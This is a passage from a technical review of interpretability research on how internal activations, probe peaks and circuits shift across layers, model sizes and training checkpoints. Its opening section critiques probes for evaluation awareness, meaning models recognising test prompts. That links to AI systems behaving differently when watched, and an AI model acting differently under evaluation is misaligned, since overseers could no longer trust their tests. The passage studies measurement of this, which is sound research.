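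Another weakness is that the two scaling studies build the direction from one kind of token and test it on another. An activation at the answer letter mostly concerns the question just answered, and the same direction may not mean the same thing at every token of an unrelated prompt. The direction points from ordinary use towards evaluation, so a probe that transferred as intended would give evaluation prompts the higher scores. Manek, however, treats ordinary use as the positive class, so a working probe would have an AUROC below 0.5, and the reported peak is the layer where the probe most strongly ranked ordinary prompts above evaluation prompts, the reverse of what was intended. Manek acknowledges the mismatch between tokens and says that the sign of the scores has no simple meaning.

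Nayan and colleagues' results also suggest that the sign is unstable. In instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.755, but the mean over all layers was 0.465, so the other layers must average below 0.5. The mean was close to 0.5 in most of their models. If a model represented evaluation awareness consistently and the direction captured it, the AUROC should stay on one side of 0.5 across many consecutive layers, and the mean should differ from 0.5.

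The same study also trained a logistic regression probe directly on SAD prompts. In Gemma 2 9B this probe reached an AUROC of 0.996, while a mean-difference probe stayed near chance. The two groups of prompts were therefore almost perfectly separable, though the probe may have relied on wording or topic. A low AUROC in the scaling studies can mean that the direction transferred badly from the 203 questions, and the best layer may just be the one where it transferred best.

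#### Peaks that move without a change in the model

Qwen3 models can run in a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning first, or without it. The weights are the same in both modes. Nayan and colleagues probed five sizes both ways:

| Qwen3 size | Relative depth, no thinking | AUROC | Relative depth, thinking | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.52 | 0.718 | 0.52 | 0.734 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.750 | 0.07 | 0.700 |
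| 4B | 0.11 | 0.748 | 0.14 | 0.729 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.727 | 0.11 | 0.778 |
| 14B | 0.85 | 0.684 | 0.15 | 0.696 |

As the model grows from 4 to 14 billion parameters, the best layer moves later without thinking but stays early with thinking. Turning thinking on in the 14B model moves the best layer from 33 to 6 and changes the AUROC by 0.012. A researcher who had only one half of this table could report a depth shift that doesn't appear in the other half.

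Changing the test prompts has a similar effect. When Nayan and colleagues moved ten Gemma models from SAD to a set of prompts with controlled formatting, the best layer moved by at least 20 layers in four of them. In the base version of Gemma 3 12B it went from layer 46 to layer 2, and in the instruction-tuned version from 16 to 47. Adding different instructions around the same SAD questions moved the best layer by at most two layers, so its position isn't pure noise, but it seems to depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

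Sampling error alone can also move a peak. With 200 prompts per class, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. Estimates for two layers share the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the difference between the estimates also has a standard error of about 0.024. A late layer with a true AUROC of 0.74 would then have a higher estimate than an early layer with a true AUROC of 0.75 in about one sample in three. Manek gives the peak for each model but not the curve across layers, so it isn't clear how many of the 11 models have a second layer within about 0.01 of the best one.

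#### How much the best layer gains by luck

The size of the AUROC is less fragile than the position. If the scores had no relation to the labels, the standard error with $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts in the two classes would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{401}{480{,}000}} \approx 0.029$$

The largest of 46 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the mean, so a 46-layer model such as Gemma 2 27B would get a best AUROC of about 0.564 by luck. Its actual best was 0.586, 3 standard errors above 0.5. The best of 46 chance scores would reach that value about one time in 15. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of tries and makes the result somewhat less likely to be luck. This is still weak evidence of any signal, so the relative depth of 0.304 for that model has little meaning.

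The other models' scores are too high to be luck. The lowest of them in Manek's table, 0.660, is more than 5 standard errors above chance. Searching for the best layer raises the score by about 0.051 on average with 16 layers and 0.068 with 64, so the extra search in a deep model adds less than 0.02.

But 0.5 with an error of 0.029 is a lenient baseline, because it assumes that the scores are unrelated to the labels. Test prompts and chat prompts contain different words, so even a random direction in activation space would often separate them somewhat. A better null baseline would come from drawing many random directions, running each through the same search over layers, and counting how often the best AUROC exceeds the probe's. For the early layers of large Qwen models, a classifier that only counts words would be a useful second baseline. If it also reached 0.75, the early peak could be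 explained without assuming that the models recognise tests.

### How models use added depth

Comparing layers by relative depth makes sense only if a deeper model spreads roughly the same computation as a shallower one over more layers. If the deeper model instead uses its extra layers for new steps at the end, layer 14 of 28 might correspond to layer 14 of 48.

Csordás, Manning and Potts tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, 1,344 maps in all, and measured the relative error

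$$\frac{\lVert h^{14B}_l - f_{lm}(h^{1.5B}_m) \rVert}{\lVert h^{14B}_l \rVert}$$

where $f_{lm}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one. The error was lowest for layers at about the same relative depth. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers and takes smaller steps.

Between these same two sizes, the evaluation probe's best layer moved from a relative depth of 0.96 to 0.021. If layers at equal relative depth correspond, it would be odd for one concept to move from the end of the network to the start. Both results could still hold, because the linear map's error depends mostly on directions with large values, and a feature with small values could move without affecting it much. For the same reason, a good linear map can't rule out a small new computation in the larger model. But together with the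 problem at the embedding layer, the correspondence makes it more likely that the two peaks reflect different signals.

Csordás and colleagues also studied how Llama 3.1 70B uses its 80 layers, mostly on ten grade-school maths problems. Each layer's contribution was a steady fraction of the residual stream's norm up to about the middle of the model, where the fraction dropped sharply. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed the model's computations at later tokens, but skipping one in the second half barely did. The second half still mattered for the token being predicted. When they applied the output matrix to intermediate layers, the prediction started to approach the final one at around the layer where the fraction dropped. Later layers therefore seem to refine the next-token probabilities rather than produce results that other layers build on. The layers that mattered were no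 deeper for harder problems or for questions with more reasoning steps.

This may partly depend on training. Small models that the group trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. They located the point where layers' contributions stop opposing the residual stream and start reinforcing it. On the grade-school problems, this point was at a relative depth of 0.75 in the instruction-tuned 1.5B and 7B models, 0.69 in the 14B model and 0.73 in the 32B model. The number of layers before that point grows with model size, but their share of the total stays about the same.

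The depth of the transition depends on the definition. The five most likely next tokens first overlapped with the final five at a relative depth of 0.86 or later in every model size. Another measure, based on the distance between the intermediate and final predictions, put the transition in one 28-layer model at layer 20 on a language task, layer 24 on competition maths, and layer 1 on the grade-school problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable. Like the best probe layer, they reduce a whole curve to the position of a single point.

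#### A low effective depth in a model that uses its layers

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, a September 2026 study of 16 models, uses the same term for something quite different, the number of distinct states that the residual stream passes through. With $c_{\ell m}$ for the CKA between the states at layers $\ell$ and $m$, the definition simplifies to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{\ell<m} c_{\ell m}}$$

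This equals $L$ if all the layers' states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same up to rotation and scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it is about 1.5. A simple calculation shows why this doesn't mean the model wastes 30 layers.

1. Suppose every layer writes something of the same size that is unrelated to all the other writes. The state at layer $m$ then contains the state at an earlier layer $\ell$ plus $m - \ell$ unrelated writes, and the CKA between the two is $\ell/m$.
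2. The sum in the formula is therefore the sum of $\ell/m$ over all pairs of layers.
3. For each $m$, the ratios from $1/m$ to $(m-1)/m$ add up to $(m-1)/2$. Adding these over all $m$ gives $L(L-1)/4$.
4. Multiplying by $2/L$ gives $(L-1)/2$. The denominator is $1 + (L-1)/2 = (L+1)/2$, so $D_{\text{eff}} = 2L/(L+1)$.

This reference value is always below 2, even though every layer does something new. It is 1.94 for 32 layers, and the value for Llama-3.1-8B is 24% lower. The default measurement was below the reference value in 15 of the 16 models, mostly because successive writes are similar. Models with random weights had $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ values within 0.018 of those for trained models, so the measure depends more on the residual design than on what a model has learned. It doesn't conflict with the results of Csordás and colleagues, who skipped layers and measured the effect.

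The gap to the reference value also changes during training in some models. In Pythia-1.4B it shrank from about 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion, while in OLMo-2 7B it stayed at 40% to 41% from 412 billion to 3.5 trillion tokens. Layers of Pythia-1.4B that look nearly interchangeable early in training are therefore more distinct by the end. This alone could move a probe's best layer between two checkpoints, so researchers who track the best layer through training should plot the full curve at each checkpoint.

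## Activations that rise at the same time as a behaviour

Researchers who follow a model through training often notice that an internal measure, such as the strength of a feature or an attention pattern, rises at the same checkpoint where the model gains an ability. This timing can suggest that whatever they are measuring produces the ability, and several well-known accounts of how language models learn started from that argument. Researchers have since tested some of these accounts by changing the training.

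### What the argument from timing needs

When an activation and a behaviour rise together, the timing suggests a connection only if coincidence is unlikely, which depends on how close together the checkpoints are. Pythia has only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, at step 1,000. Around that step, heads that attend to the preceding token appear, most crosscoder features change direction, and the output matrix reorganises. Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits began to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens, which is roughly steps 1,000 to 4,800 in Pythia. An ability that develops in the same period will seem to arrive at the same time as any of these changes.

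Even with dense checkpoints, a measured structure and an ability can increase together because they share a cause. For example, a model's later layers might learn to use the output of earlier layers, which could make both the structure and the ability possible without either causing the other.

Comparing model sizes adds another problem, because larger models may develop the same activations earlier in training. In the four Pythia sizes Trott studied, the previous-token heads appeared slightly earlier in larger models, and their attention rose more steeply and peaked higher. Part of a gap between two sizes at an early checkpoint could therefore close later. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the model's predictions.

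### Induction heads

The classic case for the argument is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is "kite lamp drum kite":

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "lamp" now also holds the information that "kite" came before.
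2. At the second "kite", the induction head searches for positions that "kite" came before. It finds "lamp" and attends to it.
3. The head raises the score of "lamp" as the next token.

This takes two heads in different layers, so a standard one-layer model can't do it. To score a head, researchers use random tokens, so that ordinary knowledge of language can't help. For a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by the first $s-1$ of them again, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the prefix-matching score as

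$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{p,q}$ is the share of its attention that the head at position $p$ gives to position $q$. With the sequence "kite lamp drum kite lamp", the score is the average of the attention from the second "kite" to the first "lamp" and from the second "lamp" to "drum". If these are 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Olsson and colleagues also required the head to raise the score of the token it attends to.

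"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared the formation of induction heads with in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. It measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same window, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

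Olsson and colleagues also changed the attention mechanism, which matches a query from one token against a key from another. They let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning than the shared timing alone, although the change could also help a model in other ways.

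The group was more cautious about large models, where it graded its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as only correlational. It had 200 snapshots of each small model, about 50 million tokens apart, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, at token counts that roughly double each time. The 10-layer model, for example, has snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window when induction heads form. The group also removed heads one by one from small models, but not from large ones because of the cost. Larger models also have room for other mechanisms that need several layers, which could form at the same time as induction heads and account for more of the in-context learning.

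### Later tests of the induction account

Part of the problem was the measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues' score was almost the same for models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters, although few-shot ability, learning a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, usually improves a lot with size. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) distinguished this kind of score from few-shot accuracy. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate, in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model,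 with 70 million parameters, both types mattered about equally, which supports the caution about extrapolating from small models.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training. Induction could therefore be a necessary step toward few-shot learning, even if the finished model barely needs it for that. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings but a modified loss. They left out every token that could be predicted by copying from an earlier pair of tokens, so the model gained nothing from learning to copy them. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

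At step 5,000, the altered model repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the standard model. A control that dropped the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the loss of copying came from the choice of tokens. The group then tested 34 tasks whose answers the model can't copy, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. At the end of training, the altered model got 19.5% right and the standard model 20.6%. When no example in the prompt shared the correct answer, the altered model scored higher, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, although the altered model's loss curve had no bump.

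The timing argument identified a real event but linked it to the wrong ability. The gap between the losses at tokens 50 and 500 mostly reflects copying. At positions where copying can't help, the gap showed no sudden rise in the standard model either. Some caution is still needed because the main results come from one seed, the altered model kept a few weak induction heads, and accuracies were only near 20%, so stronger models could well show differences.

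Evidence from comparing finished models is more limited. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a positive but non-significant rank correlation between the highest induction score and in-context gains across eight small models (0.57, p = 0.139). Removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head did at least as much damage as removing the head.

The timing of induction heads also depends on the training set-up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a minimal task, the time until a head emerges grows with the square of the context length. If that carried over to ordinary training, a head would take four times as long to emerge when the context length doubled. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the relation between emergence time and final validation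 loss is not monotonic, so a model whose heads emerge earlier isn't necessarily better.

### Suppressing an internal structure during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) included the test in their study from the start. They trained BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, and tracked syntactic attention structure, the tendency of particular heads to attend to a word's grammatical relations, such as from a verb to its object. They measured this structure by how often attention alone identifies the word that a given word depends on.

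This structure appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, jumped slightly later. This order would be expected if the structure produces the ability, but across finished models with different seeds, the group found no correlation between the structure's strength and the model's abilities.

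To test the link, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum runs over grammatically connected pairs of words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention to grammatical neighbours, and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, the results were:

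| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure prevented the jump in grammatical ability, which is causal evidence, unlike a match in timing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems slightly too strong, because the suppressed model still scored 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the penalty may also have stopped the model from using nearby words that it needs for other reasons. Promoting the structure didn't improve grammar and made the loss much worse, so ranking the standard and promoted models by the strength of their syntactic attention would put the worse model first.

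### Grokking: gradual change before a sudden jump

An internal measure can also change long before the behaviour does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

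The group worked out the finished network's algorithm. For inputs $a$ and $b$, its score for each possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

over just five values of $k$. At the correct answer, all five cosines equal 1 and add up, while at other answers they partly cancel. Nanda and colleagues turned this into two measures that they could apply to every checkpoint. Restricted loss keeps only the waves at the five frequencies in the output. Excluded loss removes those waves and measures the damage on the training pairs, so it stays low while the network relies on memorised answers.

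The network memorised the training data until epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was building the general algorithm during this period, but its memorised part was presumably still interfering with its answers to unseen pairs. Test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed the memorised part.

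Searching for whatever changes at the jump would therefore be misleading. The sum of squared weights fell sharply at that point, and the weights became concentrated on fewer frequencies, but both changes are signs of the clean-up. The algorithm itself had formed over the preceding 8,000 epochs.

Researchers derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, a limitation that Barez and colleagues describe as typical. A checkpoint that solved the task with other frequencies would score badly, much as a dictionary from the last Pythia checkpoint can fail to fit an early one. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't predict when a jump will happen.

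### Jumps that thresholds and averages create or hide

Whether a curve looks sudden depends partly on how a researcher scores the model. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises by 0.1 per checkpoint and errors are independent. If the test counts only fully correct answers, the score is the per-digit accuracy raised to the fifth power, so it stays near zero for several checkpoints and then climbs steeply. Suppose the same model also learns five unrelated skills, one per checkpoint, and the loss on each falls from 1 to 0 in a single step. The average loss across the five skills then falls steadily by 0.2 per checkpoint, even though the model learns each skill suddenly.

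| Checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per digit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Whole answer correct | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average loss over the five skills | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

If a model steadily improves at predicting each digit of an answer, its accuracy on the whole answer can still appear to rise suddenly and late. Averaging scores can hide sudden changes too, since five skills that each improve abruptly at different times can average to a straight line.

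Chen and colleagues date a breakthrough to the checkpoint where a curve $f$ accelerates most:

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t\ \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

For whole answers, with $\Delta$ of one checkpoint, this gives checkpoint 4, although nothing special happens to the digits at that checkpoint. They note that Schaeffer and colleagues traced many apparent jumps in ability to thresholded scores such as accuracy, and checked that their own jumps in BERT remain with continuous scores. The jump in active concepts between the 160- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models hasn't been checked this way.

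Comparing only finished models of different sizes can also make a gradual change look sudden. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks on which performance seems to jump from one model size to the next, and found that the models learn them gradually during training.

The opposite error, a smooth average that hides jumps, is the subject of *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025). Their method splits the change in loss on a single example $x$ between two checkpoints into contributions from different directions $b$ in the space of weights:

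$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

Here $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights. If the gradient along $b$ is −2 and the weights move by 0.1 along it, that direction accounts for a fall of 0.2 in the loss. The full method adds a correction for curvature. The method then groups examples whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction.

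They tried this on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that involve carrying a 1. The purest of these groups was only 51% carries, compared with 97% for the new method. The new method produces more groups, which gives it more chances to find a pure one, but a group along the second of its top directions was already 90% carries. About 36% of its groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had flattened. That share may be too high, because the formula finds a point of greatest acceleration even in a gentle curve.

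Kangaslahti and colleagues found similar hidden jumps for grammatical patterns in a 40-million-parameter model of English. They measured the loss on the addition task every 20 steps, which may take too much compute for large models.

If jumps like these are common throughout training, an internal measure that rises at some checkpoint will nearly always coincide with some new skill. A stricter test is to check whether the model's predictions change on the examples the proposed mechanism should affect. Olsson and colleagues did this informally with the opening of a Harry Potter novel. While induction heads were forming, the model became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" where the name recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

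## Testing whether a stronger activation does more

Better predictions on the examples that a mechanism should affect are still only a correlation, so researchers also intervene on the activations themselves.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used it to study grammar:

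1. Write two inputs that differ in one respect. "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there with a full stop. "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her".
2. Run the model on the second sentence and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head, at one token.
3. Run the model on the first sentence, but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
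4. Measure how far the prediction moves from the full stop towards "her".

If the prediction moves, the component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences, and the rest of the model responds to it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares replacing the component's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, and with its output on an unrelated text. Replacing a value with zero can damage the model far more than replacing it with its average, as happened with massive activations.

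Steering increases or decreases an activation by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream, as Anthropic did in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, or by multiplying a component's output by a factor. This is the most direct test of whether a stronger activation does more, but the researcher has to choose the strength. Patching avoids that choice because it uses a saved activation that the same model produced.

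### Equal strengths in different models

A steering vector of fixed length changes the direction of the residual stream less when the residual stream has a larger norm. Researchers therefore often set the vector's length to a multiple of the average norm at that layer, ideally excluding tokens with massive activations. If the average norm is 100 in model A and 200 in model B, a multiple of 0.1 gives a vector of length 10 in A and 20 in B.

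Adding the same fraction of the norm to A and B can still push one further outside its normal range than the other. If the feature never exceeds 5 in A but often reaches 40 in B, adding 10 pushes A far outside its range, while adding 20 keeps B within its own. A large effect in A might then come from general damage rather than from the feature. Adding a random vector of the same length helps test for this, as does plotting the effect over a range of strengths.

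The measured effect also depends on the scale of the output. Adding 1 to the log-odds of an answer raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 99% to 99.6%. A large model that already answers nearly everything correctly can therefore look unresponsive if the researcher measures accuracy.

### Activations that predictions hardly need

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested how much of an activation a model needs in order to keep its predictions. They used three small Pythia models, OLMo-1B and three models that fill in hidden words, with eight checkpoints and six layers each. For each layer and checkpoint:

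1. They took the output of one MLP block and split it into components, each a direction with a coefficient, using four standard factorisation methods. The number of components was about half the model's width.
2. They gave every component a gate between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and tuned the gates to minimise a loss plus 0.001 times the sum of the gates. In one version, the loss was the error in reconstructing the activation. In another, it was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the gated activation in place.
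3. They inserted the gated activation on 3,000 new texts and measured the change in the output.

The table gives medians over the seven models. The shift in predictions is the KL divergence divided by the model's original loss.

| Gates tuned to preserve | Components kept | Variance not reconstructed | Shift in predictions | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 21.5% | 0.009 | 0.37 points |
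| The predictions | 6.6% | 95.9% | 0.020 | 0.80 points |

Gates tuned for prediction discarded almost all the variance in the block's output, yet the models still predicted nearly as well. Reconstruction accuracy therefore mostly measures how well a dictionary captures variation that has little effect on predictions, at least at this place in the network.

#### Half the curvature times the squared error

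Bernas and colleagues explain the gap with an approximation for small changes:

$$\text{change in predictions} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{curvature} \times \text{squared error}$$

The squared error is the average squared distance between the original and the gated activation. The curvature measures how strongly the rest of the network responds to an error in that direction. There is no linear term because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed.

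If one mask leaves a squared error of 10 in directions with a curvature of 0.01, the predictions change by 0.05. If another leaves a squared error of 1 in directions with a curvature of 1, they change by 0.5, which is ten times as much even though the squared error is ten times smaller.

Under this formula, a feature can also grow stronger while removing it has less effect. Suppose a feature's strength rises from 2 to 4 between two checkpoints while the curvature along its direction falls from 0.1 to 0.0125. The effect of removing it falls from ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 to ½ × 0.0125 × 16 = 0.1. The product also doesn't depend on the scale of the residual stream. If a developer made the whole stream ten times larger, the squared error would grow by a factor of 100 and the curvature would shrink by the same factor.

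The approximation may not hold well here, because removing 96% of the variance is not obviously a small change. Bernas and colleagues call the explanation an intuition and didn't measure the curvature directly.

#### Information at other positions

The gates changed the output of one MLP block at one token position per text, which was the last token in Pythia and OLMo and the hidden word in the other models. They didn't change the rest of the residual stream at that position, or the activations at other positions, where later attention heads could still read them. If "Mary" appears earlier in the text, removing a block's contribution at the last token doesn't remove the name from the model's activations.

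This probably explains a good part of the result. In ModernCamemBERT, a French model, the gates kept 0.8% of the components and reconstructed essentially none of the variance, but accuracy fell by only 0.23 points. Reconstructing so little is close to deleting the block's output at that position, so the block on its own seems to matter little there.

The Pythia models fit this reading. The gates kept 46.6% of the components in the 6-layer model (70 million parameters), 22.9% in the 12-layer model (160 million) and 10.1% in the 24-layer model (410 million), so the share roughly halved each time the depth doubled. This trend could mean that larger models rely on sparser concepts, but it would also appear if each block of a deeper model contributed less. Gating the block's output at every position, or gating the whole residual stream, would help separate these explanations. Reporting the effect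 of removing the block would also give a baseline for the 6.6%.

The penalty on the gates creates another difficulty. Suppose the components contribute independently, and removing one completely costs $v$. The best gate $z$ minimises

$$v(1-z)^2 + 0.001\,z \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = 1 - \frac{0.0005}{v}$$

and is 0 if $v$ is below 0.0005. With 385 components that share the variance equally, each accounts for 0.0026 of it, so the gates for reconstruction settle at 0.81. If removing the whole block changed the predictions by 0.1, each component would account for 0.00026, and all the gates tuned for predictions would close. Part of the gap between 73.0% and 6.6% could therefore come from using one penalty for two losses on different scales. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't at equal budgets or equal accuracy.

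#### The same test through training

In the Pythia models, the gates tuned for predictions typically kept 25 to 32 percentage points more of the components at the last checkpoint than at the first. In the other four models, the share kept changed by at most 3 points. The variance of the activations became concentrated in fewer directions in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and layer. The Pythia models' predictions seem to have come to depend on more directions, but a researcher who looked only at variance might conclude the opposite.

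Within a layer, a component's size is still a reasonable first guide to its effect on the loss. Ranking components by their average squared size gave a similar order to ranking them by how sensitive the loss was to their gates, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.96. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the sensitivity score multiplies a component's size by the gradient along its direction.

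### Syntax patching across sizes and checkpoints

Kumon and Yanaka applied patching to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and to Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion. Their main subject was the filler-gap dependency, in which a word like "who" stands for something missing later in the sentence. They tested seven constructions of this kind. Their score, in a simplified form, is

$$\text{score} = \log\left(\frac{p(\text{full stop})}{p(\text{her})} \cdot \frac{p^*(\text{her})}{p^*(\text{full stop})}\right)$$

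where $p$ is the probability before patching and $p^*$ the probability after it. If the full stop starts out 30 times as likely as "her", and "her" is twice as likely as the full stop after patching, the score is $\log 60 \approx 4.1$. A component with no effect scores 0.

In Pythia-1B, a few attention heads in the middle layers had high scores in all seven constructions, most clearly heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9. No such shared mechanism appeared for negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that need a context such as a negation or a question.

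The scores rose steadily over six checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000, faster in the early layers than in the late ones. The residual stream's scores for questions embedded after "know" were close to their final values by step 4,000, but its scores for pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is...") were still below their final values at step 10,000. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a corpus of English web text, so frequency is a plausible reason for the difference.

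The largest possible score grows as the model gets better at the task, so a component's score can rise without the component carrying more of the computation. Suppose the odds of the right continuation over the wrong one are 2 to 1 in both sentences at an early checkpoint and 30 to 1 at a late one. Swapping everything that distinguishes the sentences gives the full effect, which is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ early and $\log 900 \approx 6.8$ late. If a head's score rises from 0.7 to 2.0, its share of the full effect falls from 50% to 29%. Dividing each score by the full effect at the same checkpoint would correct for this.

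Kumon and Yanaka found that models with more layers processed the dependency in earlier layers. The 2.8B and 6.9B models have the same number of layers and similar score patterns, which is fairly good evidence that width didn't cause the shift.

They also tested strength directly by multiplying the outputs of the three heads in Pythia-1B by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and measuring accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. For most types of filler-gap sentence where the model had room to improve, accuracy rose steadily with the factor. It also rose for subject–verb agreement across intervening phrases, so the heads probably track sentence structure more generally. Accuracy didn't noticeably improve on several other kinds of grammar, including negative polarity items, so it's less likely that larger outputs improve accuracy on all kinds of grammar. Scaling three other heads by the same factors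 would be a further control.

So in these heads, a stronger activation does more, at least up to 1.5 times its normal size. Amplifying the corresponding heads in an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B helped much less on a test of logical inference, raising accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%.

### Circuits that keep their algorithm and change their heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a mechanism found in one model or checkpoint also exists in others. A circuit is a small part of the network, made of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, that is enough to perform a task. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations on every connection outside it with activations from an input that has a different answer, then check whether the model still gives the original answer. Tigges and colleagues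 looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four simple tasks, at training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

They analysed one task in detail. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the final Pythia-160M, some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Copy-suppression heads also lower the score of "John".

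The heads performing these functions changed during training. Head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, roughly step 14,000. Near the end of training, the main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also lost its function while another head gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable. Tracking a single head could therefore mislead a researcher, as could tracking one of the short-lived repetition features.

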